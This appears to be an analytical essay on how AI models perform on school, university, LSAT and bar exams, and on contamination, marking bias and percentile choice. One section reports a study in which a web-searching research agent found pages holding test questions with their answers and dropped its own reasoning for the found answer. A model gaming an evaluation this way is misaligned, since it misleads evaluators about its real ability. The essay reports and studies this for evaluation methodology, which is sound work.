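Nobody appears to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 model on the Dutch national exams. The latest version of the Delft group's public data, de Winter, Dodou and Eisma's *Supplementary data for the paper*, dates from May 2025, and its description still covers only o1-preview and GPT-4o. Researchers still test models in Dutch. *The Shared Word* (2026) introduces a set of Dutch word puzzles, of which the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) solved 39.3%. It also lists several other Dutch benchmarks, but none is built on the national exams.

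The nearest recent evidence comes from Japan, where the Tokyo AI company LifePrompt gave the newest ChatGPT model the University of Tokyo's 2026 entrance exams, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). GizChina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 on the natural sciences exam, 50 points more than the best human applicant, with full marks in mathematics. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had failed to reach the university's minimum passing score.

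Aliyeva reports in *ChatGPT beat top Japanese university applicants in entrance exams* that LifePrompt also gave the model the questions as images, so nobody had to describe the figures. That removes the main reservation about the Delft result, at least for a newer model. GPT-5.2 would very probably do as well as o1-preview on a Dutch mathematics exam, even with the figures, and the exam could then measure little beyond how often the model made careless mistakes. The Dutch language exam would be a more informative test, because its only scores come from 2024 and are based on questions that a program extracted.

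## Had the models already seen the exams?

Dutch pupils sat the 2023 Mathematics B exam on 11 May 2023, and the answer key went online soon afterwards. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff of o1-preview and GPT-4o, so the training data for both models may have included the questions and answers. Memorization could therefore partly explain their high scores on that exam.

### How an exam gets into training data

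The most obvious leak would be training data that included both an exam and its answer key. Dutch exams and their official answers are public, and other people publish their own solutions. TU Delft's *Eindexamen wiskunde B, vwo* (2024), for example, contains worked solutions to the May 2024 paper.

Near copies are harder to define. The last question on that paper asked for the radius of the sun's small orbit around the centre of gravity it shares with Jupiter. The exam gave Jupiter's mass as 2 × 10²⁷ kg, the sun's as 2 × 10³⁰ kg and the distance between them as 8 × 10⁸ km, so the radius is about a thousandth of the distance, or 800,000 km. Caspers (2024), in *Misschien was het wel een heel goed wiskunde B-examen*, thought the same calculation could have been an introductory exercise in a textbook chapter. A model has probably seen many such exercises, but so have pupils, whose teachers set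 them as practice. Contamination becomes a problem when a question is so close to an earlier one that a model can earn the marks by remembering the answer, without using the method.

Reading exams have a leak of their own, because the passages may have appeared in the press long before the exam.

### Were the 2022 English papers safe?

De Winter used only English papers from 2022, after ChatGPT's cutoff, and wrote that this ensured the training data contained neither the exams nor the answer keys. This is probably true of the questions and keys, but the passages could have been published before the cutoff. One text on the July paper, titled "European ruling", was about the "right to be forgotten". The European Union's highest court established that right in May 2014, so the article may well have been online for years by then.

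Having read an article before isn't enough to answer most questions about it. Gap-filling questions are the exception, because the original article contains the missing words. The July paper's question about terrorists was one of these, and ChatGPT filled the gap only when asked again. A model that had memorized the article probably wouldn't have needed a second request.

De Winter gives no publication dates for the passages, but researchers may be able to find them. A note at the end of the 2024 mathematics paper, which Caspers reproduces, refers readers to the marking booklet for the sources of the exam's texts and pictures. If the English booklets also list sources, researchers could compare a model's scores on passages from before and after its cutoff. They could also ask the questions without the passages. A score well above guessing would mean that the model either remembered the articles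 or could answer from general knowledge. Until someone runs such tests, we can't rule out that the models had already read the passages in the 2022 exams, though they could not have seen the answers.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

The claim that an exam is too new to have been in a model's training data depends on the cutoff date the company states. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies publish these dates to tell users when a model's information may be out of date, not to guarantee what the training data left out. A cutoff date may also cover only the main phase of training, and companies can introduce newer information later when they train the model on people's ratings of its answers.

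Their example is a GPT-4o version from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers concede that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, and regard only the model's release date as a strict limit.

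Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured cutoffs instead. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Many models had more than one such date, and the table gives the last:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (a later version than de Winter's) | September 2021 | April 2022 |
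| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | January 2025 |

If a model's knowledge continues past its stated cutoff, it may have seen an exam that the study treats as new. Most of the errors that Pęzik and colleagues found were cases where knowledge ended before the stated date, which makes a study safer than it looks. GPT-3.5 is the main exception. Its knowledge dropped in September 2021 but did not reach its final low level until April 2022, a month before Dutch pupils sat the first of de Winter's English papers. If the version de Winter used was similar, the gap between the end of its knowledge and that exam was much shorter than the stated cutoff suggests.

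A model's measured cutoff also depends on the subject tested. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that on financial facts, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, although Pęzik and colleagues found that it could answer questions about news from 2023. A model can evidently answer questions about a month's news but not about company results from the same month, so a news test can't settle whether an exam paper from that month was in the training data. Asking the model for its cutoff is no more reliable, since GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years too early by Pęzik and colleagues' measure.

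### Unpublished exams and searches for matching text

Law professors avoided much of this problem by writing new exams. Nobody could have published answers to the Minnesota, Wollongong or Maryland finals before the models were trained. On the Maryland exams, o3 relied on an overruled Supreme Court decision, which suggests that its training data ended at the stated cutoff, at least for that topic. Hargreaves, in Hong Kong, used past exams, which may have circulated among students. Even a new exam can resemble an old one, because law teachers test the same doctrines and sometimes reuse the same kinds of accident. Outsiders also can't rerun an exam that is kept secret.

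Researchers can also search the training data for the questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched several large public collections of web text for exact matches and found, in one of them, 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects that is widely used to compare models. This method requires access to the training data, which OpenAI does not publish. It also misses translations and rewordings, and a match shows only that the model could have learned from the text, not that it remembered it. OpenAI screened for leaked questions when it tested GPT-4 on exams and reported that they made only a marginal difference, but de Winter warned that the screening could both miss leaks and raise false alarms.

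### How much does contamination raise a score?

Recent estimates of how much prior exposure raises scores range from a few percentage points to about twenty. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions, and an estimated gain of 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points depending on the category. The researchers also reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, and six models scored 7.0 points lower on average and 19.8 points lower in law. That drop is an unreliable measure of memory because indirect wording may make a question harder for anyone. The law sample is also small, since 100 questions over six subjects leaves fewer than twenty for law.

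Leaking tests to a model on purpose gives a cleaner comparison. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six complete tests, mostly in mathematics, repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged only 53.3% on those tests, even though it had trained on every question, and the clean copy averaged 42.5%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples and none of the tests, scored 61.2%.

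Contamination can therefore raise a score by ten points without making a poor model perfect. On a 76-point Dutch mathematics exam, a gain of 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points would add about two to four points.

### The Dutch mathematics re-run

De Winter and colleagues repeated their mathematics test with the exam of 23 May 2024, which was held after the models' stated training cutoff. Out of 76 points, o1-preview scored 71 (97.8th percentile among the 13,134 pupils), GPT-4o scored 60 (89.1st), and o1-mini, which had not taken the 2023 exam, scored 72 (98.3rd).

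The two models that took both papers scored lower on the 2024 one. They may have remembered some of the 2023 answers, or the 2024 paper may have been harder. The pupils' results can help to separate these explanations, because the 2023 pupils had not seen their paper beforehand. If a model's score fell about as much as the pupils' average, difficulty is enough to explain the drop, but a much larger drop makes it more likely that the model remembered some of the answers.

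Caspers estimated that pupils earned about 51% of the points in 2024, or 38.8 out of 76. The official grades give the same number. Wooning and Weemink, who manage the grading at the exam board and at Cito, report in *Normering is geen sinecure* (2025) a mean grade of 6.7 in both 2023 and 2024, with corrections for difficulty of 1.9 and 2.1. Solving the grade formula for the 2024 score gives (6.7 − 2.1) × 76 ÷ 9 = 38.8 points.

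| Candidate | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 75 (average of two sittings) | 71 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 64 (average of two sittings) | 60 | −4 |
| Average pupil | 40.6 | about 38.8 | about −1.8 |

The pupils' average could also have fallen because the 2024 pupils were weaker. The rules in Staatscourant (2024), the Dutch government gazette, let the exam board use pretests, teachers' judgments and past corrections to separate ability from difficulty. For example, according to the 2024 pretest for Mathematics A, a different subject, the paper was 1.1 grade points harder than the previous year's and the pupils were 0.5 grade points more able, so the average score alone would have hidden part of the difference in difficulty. For Mathematics B, the equal mean grades imply that the board judged the 2023 and 2024 pupils about equally able, and the official report on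 Examenblad also compares the two groups by mean grade. The extra 0.2 in the correction is worth about 1.7 score points, nearly the whole fall in the pupils' average. In Cito's *QuickScan CSE VWO wiskunde B* (2024), 64% of the 766 teachers who responded called the paper hard or too hard, and 78% called it too long.

The harder paper thus explains about two of the four points each model lost. The models' percentiles, which account for the paper's difficulty, also fell. In 2023, 3.9% of pupils scored higher than GPT-4o did on its first attempt and 7.0% scored higher than it did on its second. In 2024, 10.9% scored higher. For o1-preview, the share rose from almost none to 2.2%. Both changes are in the direction a leak would produce.

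The score differences are also small enough to have other causes. GPT-4o's two attempts at the 2023 paper differed by four points on the same questions. On the 2024 paper, o1-preview lost a point for a rounding error and got question 9 wrong, though it answered that question correctly in 89% of 250 further attempts. The pupils and the models also did not take quite the same exam. A paper that is too long can lower pupils' marks, but not those of a model that finishes in under twenty minutes. Only the models could lose marks because a drawing was missing. For example, one 2024 question asked for a proof about the angles between planets, which the paper showed in a diagram.

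De Winter and colleagues reasonably conclude that the lower scores look like a coincidence and that nothing indicates the cutoff explains them. In their abstract, they go further and suggest that contamination "was not a factor", which one re-run cannot show. A leak of ordinary size would have added two to four points, about as much as GPT-4o's score varied between two attempts at the same exam paper. The check could have detected a model that got most of its 2023 score from memory, but not one that gained only a few points that way.

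The more important result is o1-preview's 71, which beat nearly all pupils on a paper that was probably new to the model. The evidence for its ability in school mathematics therefore does not depend on the 2023 score. De Winter and colleagues call contamination of the 2024 test impossible. That is strictly true for GPT-4o, because the version they used dates from 13 May 2024, ten days before the exam. But OpenAI released o1-preview in September, after the answers had gone online, so for that model the claim depends on the stated training cutoff.

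A stronger design would give each model several older and several newer papers, many times each, and compare both sets with the pupils' results.

### A perfect LSAT score

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* comes closer to that design. Its author, Bonmu Ku, gave eight reasoning models all 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, which was given after their stated cutoffs, and 1,037 questions from ten older tests that they could have seen. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 correctly. GPT-5 missed one, which still earns the top score of 180.

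If the models had been reciting memorized answers, they should have done better on the older tests. The table gives the share of correct answers for the six stronger models. Ku could switch off the thinking phase (the reasoning before the answer) for only two of them.

| Model | Older tests | April 2025 test | Older tests, thinking off | April 2025 test, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
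| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 96.1% | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 98.7% | | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 100% | | |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 92.2% | | |

With thinking on, three models did better on the new test and three on the old ones. That is good evidence against a large leak, but a small one would be hard to detect in models that score 98%. It would be easier to detect in the two weakest models. One scored about the same on both sets, and the other scored 63.2% on the old tests and 53.2% on the new one. Ku attributes that gap to noise, because that model's score on the new test ranged from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt.

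With thinking switched off, GPT-5 got four fewer of the 77 new questions right and Claude Opus 4 got six fewer, mostly in logical reasoning. The drop suggests that the models worked out at least some of their answers, since a remembered answer needs no intermediate steps. But without thinking, both models did better on the old tests than on the new one, by 2.0 and 4.5 points. Memory could explain these gaps, but so could chance, since 4.5 points is only three or four questions on the new test.

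Ku also shuffled the answer options, mainly to test whether models favour certain positions. Each model's accuracy on the older questions changed by less than one percentage point. The shuffle is a weak test for contamination. A model that had learned only that the answer to a question was C would fail once the right option moved to A, but a model that remembers the text of the right option will find it under any letter.

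Kimi K2 Thinking's perfect score depended partly on luck, since the model missed one question after the shuffle and three when the prompt demanded only a letter. Its cutoff is also uncertain. Ku gives December 2024, while Pęzik and colleagues list July 2025 as the stated cutoff for the closely related Kimi K2, though they measured its knowledge as ending in January. The result does not rest on this model alone. DeepSeek-R1 also answered all 77 questions correctly under two of Ku's three prompts, and its stated cutoff and the one Pęzik and colleagues measured are both July 2024, nine months before the test.

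### When the model can search the web

An exam written after the training cutoff offers no protection if the model can look up the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that search the web repeatedly while they work on a question. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, using six sets of medical questions. In one set, MedMCQA, it opened pages containing both the question and its answer for about 24% of 2,089 questions. It got over 95% of those right, often dropping its own reasoning in favor of the answer it had found. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 sampled questions from another set.

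Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks of this kind raise scores by up to 4%, but the evidence is weak. On 149 very hard questions, the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 where its searches turned up no pages linked to the test. It got 16 of those 77 right and 21 of the other 72, a gap that could easily be chance, and the two groups contain different questions. The researchers detected a full leaked answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most two percentage points. On MedMCQA, the same comparison gives the opposite result, presumably because the agent searched longest on the questions it found hardest.

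The early chatbots in the exam studies could not search the web, but current ones can, and they can easily find the answer key to last year's Dutch paper. A test run a month after the exam can also overstate the risk of cheating, because the chatbot may find an answer key that was not yet online when pupils sat the exam. Wang and colleagues recommend running such tests in an isolated environment and publishing the record of searches and visited pages, so that others can check where an answer came from.

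## Who marked the answers, and did the marking favour or penalise the chatbot?

Even when a chatbot has not seen an exam before, its grade depends on who marks it, especially when the exam consists of essays, as most of the law-school exams did.

### How much human markers disagree

Two competent markers often give the same law essay different grades. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on marking written law answers up to October 2026, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, meaning that about 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the essays and about 42% came from the professors or from chance.

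The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, but the average of only two would have a reliability of 0.73. Both figures follow from a standard formula. If one marker has reliability r, the average of n markers has reliability n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

More recent German results are similar. In a mock exam for beginners, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts using the model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale with a pass mark of 4. In another experiment, a points scheme cut the spread between markers from 5.25 points to 2.94.

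At Minnesota, Hong Kong and Maryland, one marker generally graded one chatbot script per course. Differences between markers raise grades as often as they lower them, so they can't explain why ChatGPT finished at or near the bottom of all four Minnesota classes. But they could easily turn an A- into a B+ on a single Maryland exam.

### Polish, length and odd answers

Nagl cites research showing that grades rise with the length of an answer, the amount of legal jargon in it and the legibility of the handwriting. Length and jargon favour a chatbot, which can fill any word limit and use plenty of technical terms. In University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the law professor Eric Posner says that the marks for the first exams in a batch also influence the marks for later ones.

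Fluent prose can also hide weak reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models write judgments for the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee at first thought the judgments were legally sound, because they read like professional documents. After a closer reading it failed all three, much as the land law marker in Hong Kong had failed ChatGPT. Fluent prose therefore probably raises a chatbot's grade most when the marker is in a hurry.

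That effect makes the grade a less accurate measure of legal ability. But a cheating student would benefit from it, so a study of cheating that removed it would underestimate the risk.

An odd answer can raise or lower the grade, depending on who the marker thinks wrote it. In the Minnesota constitutional law exam, ChatGPT brought up the takings clause, which the course had not covered. A marker who thinks a student wrote this may assume some outside reading and look for a point worth crediting, while one who knows a machine wrote it may take it as proof that the machine didn't understand the question. None of the exam studies measured this effect, so its size is unknown.

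### Did the markers notice?

The exam studies varied widely in what the markers knew and in how many of the chatbots' scripts they recognised. The table includes a trial at the University of Reading in England, where researchers slipped GPT-4's answers into psychology exams.

| Study | What the markers knew | Machine scripts they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | One script in the pile was ChatGPT's | Two of three markers guessed which |
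| Wollongong | Nothing | None of 10 |
| Reading | Nothing | 4 of 63 |
| Hong Kong | A chatbot wrote the answers | Not blind |
| Maryland, 2025 | A chatbot wrote the answers | Not blind |
| Delft, English exams | A chatbot wrote the answers | Not blind |

The Minnesota markers co-wrote the study, so they had the advantage of knowing there was a machine's script to find. Even so, their success is unlikely to have been luck. The three classes with essays had 19, 40 and 75 students. If each marker had picked a script at random, at least two of them would have been right only about once in 400 tries.

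Markers could have recognised ChatGPT's essays by their flawless typing, topics from outside the course and formulaic structure. Choi and colleagues mention its habit of adding introductory sentences and conclusions.

Nobody has reported whether the two markers became suspicious before or after deciding on a grade, or whether suspicion made them stricter. The multiple-choice questions offer a rough check, because the markers' judgement could not affect those results. ChatGPT ranked higher on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions, so there is no sign that suspicion lowered the essay marks much. The gap could also reflect markers slightly rewarding polished writing, though there are other possible explanations, such as the different mix of exams.

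The Wollongong tutors had little reason to be suspicious, since the students had sat a supervised exam and the chatbot's answers were handwritten. The tutors were interviewed after the marking, once they had learned which papers were fake. According to the University of Wollongong, three of them said they wouldn't have caught the papers online either. They were guessing about a situation they had not faced, but their answers suggest that handwriting was not the only reason the fake papers were hard to spot.

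Handwriting may also have made the chatbot's marks slightly too high, because the people who copied out its answers were not under exam pressure and may have written more neatly than the students. Differences between the tutors matter more. Each tutor marked only two of the ten papers, and a strict or lenient tutor could have raised or lowered any one paper by several marks.

### Sixty-three scripts in the Reading psychology exams

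*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of the same kind. In summer 2023, the researchers set up accounts for 33 invented students and submitted 63 scripts to five psychology exams, which also received 1,134 scripts from real students. Students took the exams online at home. Some exams required four short answers of up to 200 words each, and others required one essay of 1,500 words.

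GPT-4 wrote its answers from a standard prompt that asked for references to academic literature. The researchers removed any reference list at the end but otherwise left the text unchanged. They used every answer GPT-4 generated, so they could not have picked the best ones.

The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students who did not know about the trial but did know about ChatGPT, which was in the news every day. Their department had told them to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true", material the course had not taught, and references that did not support the claims. Some had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its replies with answers they found suspicious.

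They flagged four of the 63 scripts and mentioned AI for only two of those. All four were from short-answer exams. Nobody flagged any of the 17 essays, though the essay submission system also compared each one with a large database of other texts.

Scarfe and colleagues found that markers detected 6% of the scripts, and they think this rate is probably too high for real cheating, because a student would edit the text. But the rate may understate how often markers were suspicious, because a script counted as detected only if the marker reported it as possible misconduct. A marker with a hunch but no proof might well have said nothing, and the two successful Minnesota markers had only a hunch. The Reading result clearly shows that a university would rarely have caught these scripts, but it is weaker evidence that markers could not tell them from students' work.

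GPT-4's scripts scored about five percentage points higher on average than the real students' scripts, which is half a degree class in the British system. Only 16% of student scripts scored above GPT-4's median grade in the same exam. However, GPT-4 scored near the bottom of the class in the final-year exam, though that exam included only three of its scripts.

The markers didn't know a chatbot had written these scripts, so knowing the author can't have biased the grades, which makes them more trustworthy than most. But Scarfe and colleagues left the four detected scripts out of the grades they reported, which could have moved the average in either direction. Some of the students had probably used AI too, since they sat the exams at home. If AI raised those students' marks, GPT-4's lead over students who didn't use it was larger than the reported five points.

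### When the markers knew

In Hong Kong, the marking was probably biased against ChatGPT, because the markers had low expectations of it. At least one of the ten failures was narrow, so even slight hostility could have changed the pass rate. It would have had less effect on the difference between ChatGPT's results on general essays and on problem questions, unless the markers who set problem questions were also the most hostile.

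The Maryland professors knew they were marking o3's answers, and they were writing a paper about the result. An A+ would be a more striking finding than a B, which may have encouraged them to mark generously. They may also have been reluctant to give a program the best grade in the class. The published grades can't show whether either of these affected the marking.

In *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s*, Blair-Stanek, Gifford and colleagues proposed a better design for the next round, in which professors would mark without knowing which scripts were the model's. They would tell the model to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes, as students do when short of time, and the registrar would paste its answers into the normal exam software. Afterwards, the professors could test whether they were able to tell the model's scripts apart from the students'.

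It is unclear whether the professors marked openly or blind in spring 2026. The ABA Journal describes the test of GPT-5.5 as a repeat of the 2025 experiment, but that does not settle the question. If they marked openly in both years, a steady bias would cancel out when comparing the two models. The rise from GPT-4 to o3 was too large for a change in the professors' attitude to explain. But the difference between o3 and GPT-5.5 was only about a tenth of a grade point, and a switch from open to blind marking could have produced it alone.

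At Delft, the marker of the English exams also knew the answers came from ChatGPT, but the official key left little room for bias, and only 49 of the 141 points came from open questions. If the marker had been too generous on one in ten of those points, or about five, ChatGPT's average grade would have been about 0.3 too high (9 × 5 ÷ 141). That much generosity is unlikely under such a strict key, and it would not have changed any conclusion about whether ChatGPT passed.

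Marking mathematics answers takes somewhat more judgment, because a pupil can earn part of the points for a wrong answer. The marker in that study was also one of the researchers. But o1-preview got nearly everything right, and marking a complete and correct solution takes little judgment.

### Language models as markers

Marking takes a long time, so researchers who test many models on thousands of answers often use a language model as the marker, as Sukel did for the exams in Dutch. According to Nagl, the leading legal benchmarks have since 2025 settled on a method in which experts write a rubric for each task, listing what an answer must contain and what each part is worth, and a model checks the answers against it.

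The best evidence on this method comes from student scripts that professors had already graded. Six law professors, including Posner and Daniel Schwarcz (one of the Minnesota markers), had GPT-5 mark 205 scripts from four American final exams. Depending on the exam, the correlation between its marks and the professors' was 0.66 to 0.80 when GPT-5 had little guidance, and 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's own rubric.

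One of the professors also regraded a single question. The two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, though the gap could have been chance. Among the biggest disagreements, the researchers found mistakes by both the professor and the model. In University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Quoted in Reuters* (2025), Schwarcz says it is impossible to know whether the human or the AI grades were better. Posner thinks most exams have a range of reasonable grades, not one objective grade. If so, a correlation of 0.93 between a model and one professor may be close to the best possible.

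German exams have given more mixed results. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, tested 27 models on 71 criminal-law scripts and 16 public-law scripts. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two markers give identical grades and around 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. GPT-5 did best, and its agreement with the human markers depended heavily on what it received:

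| Material given to GPT-5 | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction only | 0.309 | 0.576 |
| Sample solution | 0.392 | 0.793 |
| Rubric | 0.557 | 0.846 |
| Sample solution and rubric | 0.599 | 0.911 |

The public-law figure equals the agreement between the course instructor and human assistants who had the same rubric, but it comes from only 16 answers to one case. The criminal-law scripts were much longer, about 6,600 words on average, because students had several months to write them. Research assistants had graded them from a sample solution, and a legal expert wrote the rubric separately for the study. The rubric GPT-5 followed may therefore have differed from the human markers' standards, which would lower the agreement.

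Al Zubaer and colleagues have no figure for how well the criminal-law markers agreed with each other. If those markers were no more consistent than the American professors of 1968, 0.599 would be about the level of agreement between two human markers.

The results do not carry over from one version of a model to the next. With both the sample solution and the rubric, GPT-5.1 reached 0.086 in criminal law and 0.361 in public law, worse than it did without either. GPT-5.2 rose to 0.431 and 0.873. A researcher who checked GPT-5 against human markers and then switched to GPT-5.1 would have had a much worse marker without any warning.

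Outside law, studies of British student essays have found that models avoid extreme marks. University of Cambridge researchers compared AI and human marking of 761 psychology essays from three universities. The AI systems and human markers agreed on the degree class between 35% and 65% of the time, and the AI often misjudged the best and worst essays, according to Irish Legal News' *AI grading risks 'homogenised' university marking, Cambridge study warns*. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* likewise describes models that marked strong essays down and weak ones up.

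A marker who squeezed grades in this way would give a poor answer from an early model too high a mark and an excellent answer from a current model too low a mark. The marker's grades would therefore understate how much chatbots had improved.

Models may also mark unusual but defensible answers more harshly than people do. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners disagreed on a point the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 language models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the defensible minority view.

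### How a high correlation can hide the wrong grade

Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. The calculation subtracts each marker's average, so adding the same number of points to every script doesn't change the correlation. Nagl points out that even with a perfect correlation, every grade could be three points too high.

The official grades for the 16 German public-law scripts ranged from 1 to 15, and five were below the pass mark of 4. A model that gave every script three points more than its official grade would have a correlation of 1 with the official grades, but it would pass all 16.

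Quadratic weighted kappa falls when one marker grades consistently higher than another, because it compares the grades themselves. When two markers' grades differ only by a constant d, kappa equals 2s² ÷ (2s² + d²), where s is the standard deviation of the grades. With the public-law scripts' standard deviation of 3.93 and a shift of 3, kappa is about 0.77. That still looks like good agreement, though the shift would have changed nearly a third of the results from fail to pass.

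If the same marker grades everyone on a curve, a constant shift in the marks does no harm because each student's rank stays the same. The shift becomes a serious problem when there is a fixed pass mark, or when people mark the students and a model marks only the chatbot. The chatbot's grade, and any percentile calculated from it, then includes the whole shift.

The Polish exam combined both conditions. After the official committee marked the three machine-written judgments, Karp and colleagues had GPT-4o mark them as well, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

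| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.80, the same as GPT-5's best result on the American exams without a rubric. Three scripts are far too few for a correlation to mean much, but they show that marks can correlate well and still be badly wrong. GPT-4o's marks were 51 to 77 points too high, and they reduced a 29-point gap between the best and worst judgments to five points.

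The committee and GPT-4o nearly agreed on language and style, which were worth 10 points. The committee gave 7 points each to GPT-4.1 and Claude, and GPT-4o gave them 8 each. The markers disagreed about the law, where the committee found invented articles and provisions that did not apply.

Karp and colleagues conclude that using language models as markers in law is premature. Their evidence supports this for GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, which also did much worse than GPT-5 on the German scripts. It can't show whether GPT-4o was too generous to machines, because GPT-4o marked no judgments written by human candidates, but earlier work they cite found that models rate machine-written text too favourably. Models usually give higher marks than people do, as Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports for British essays, but chatbots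 that marked a question from the 2024 Dutch exam were slightly stricter than people.

Nagl, who works on marking systems of this kind, concludes that the evidence supports using rubric-guided models for feedback on practice exams, for benchmarks that compare models, and for assisting human examiners. No study has validated them for grading exams for credit without an examiner. Few of the studies in the review report how far their human markers agreed with each other, so there is often no solid basis for claiming that a model marks as well as a person.

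Nagl recommends comparing the model's grades with those of people who graded a sample of the same scripts blind and independently, and counting wrong passes and wrong fails separately. On the Polish exam, that count would have been three wrong passes out of three.

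## What does it mean to score above most human candidates?

Even a fairly graded score can have very different percentiles depending on which group of people it is compared with. On the American bar exam, a score of 270 out of 400 is just enough to pass in most states that share the exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) puts that score at the 58th percentile of a February sitting and the 37th of a July sitting. The same score is at the very bottom among people who passed.

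The best-known chatbot percentile comes from the Uniform Bar Exam. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298, in "the top 10% of test takers", and GPT-3.5 scored 213, in the bottom 10%.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The rest come from six essay questions and two longer tasks in which candidates draft a document, such as a memo, from supplied materials.

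In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. They gave it 157 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing, a total of 297. OpenAI's figure of 298 matches the total with the best prompt, not the average. One of the testers, Pablo Arredondo, had an interest in the result. Molander reports in *Just the Beginning* that he had co-founded Casetext, a company that was launching a GPT-4 tool for lawyers.

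The 2023 draft of *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, focused on whether GPT-4 had passed. It mentioned the overall percentile only in a footnote, which cited an unnamed chart "from a recent exam administration". Martínez searched OpenAI's report for a source and found none. The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles either. Illinois published charts for its own, similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, while the latest July chart puts GPT-4's score at about the 68th.

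Most law graduates first sit the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois, the February 2021 sitting had 426 repeaters and 284 first-time candidates. Repeaters also do worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. If GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking came from the February chart, as seems likely, GPT-4 was compared mostly with people who had already failed.

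### One score, four groups

July is not a clean comparison either, because about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. Martínez therefore estimated how first-time candidates score. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same average and spread, so Martínez doubled the figure to get an average total of 287.6. The spread came from New York's pass rate. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is

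σ = (x − μ) ÷ z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the average and z is the number of standard deviations from the average at which the observed share of candidates would fail. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is about 10 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

The same curve can also be used to compare GPT-4 with people who passed. About 31% of first-timers score below the passing score of 270, and about 62% score below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore beats (62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31), or about 45%, of those who pass. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which is the paper's figure for a score of 300.

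| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
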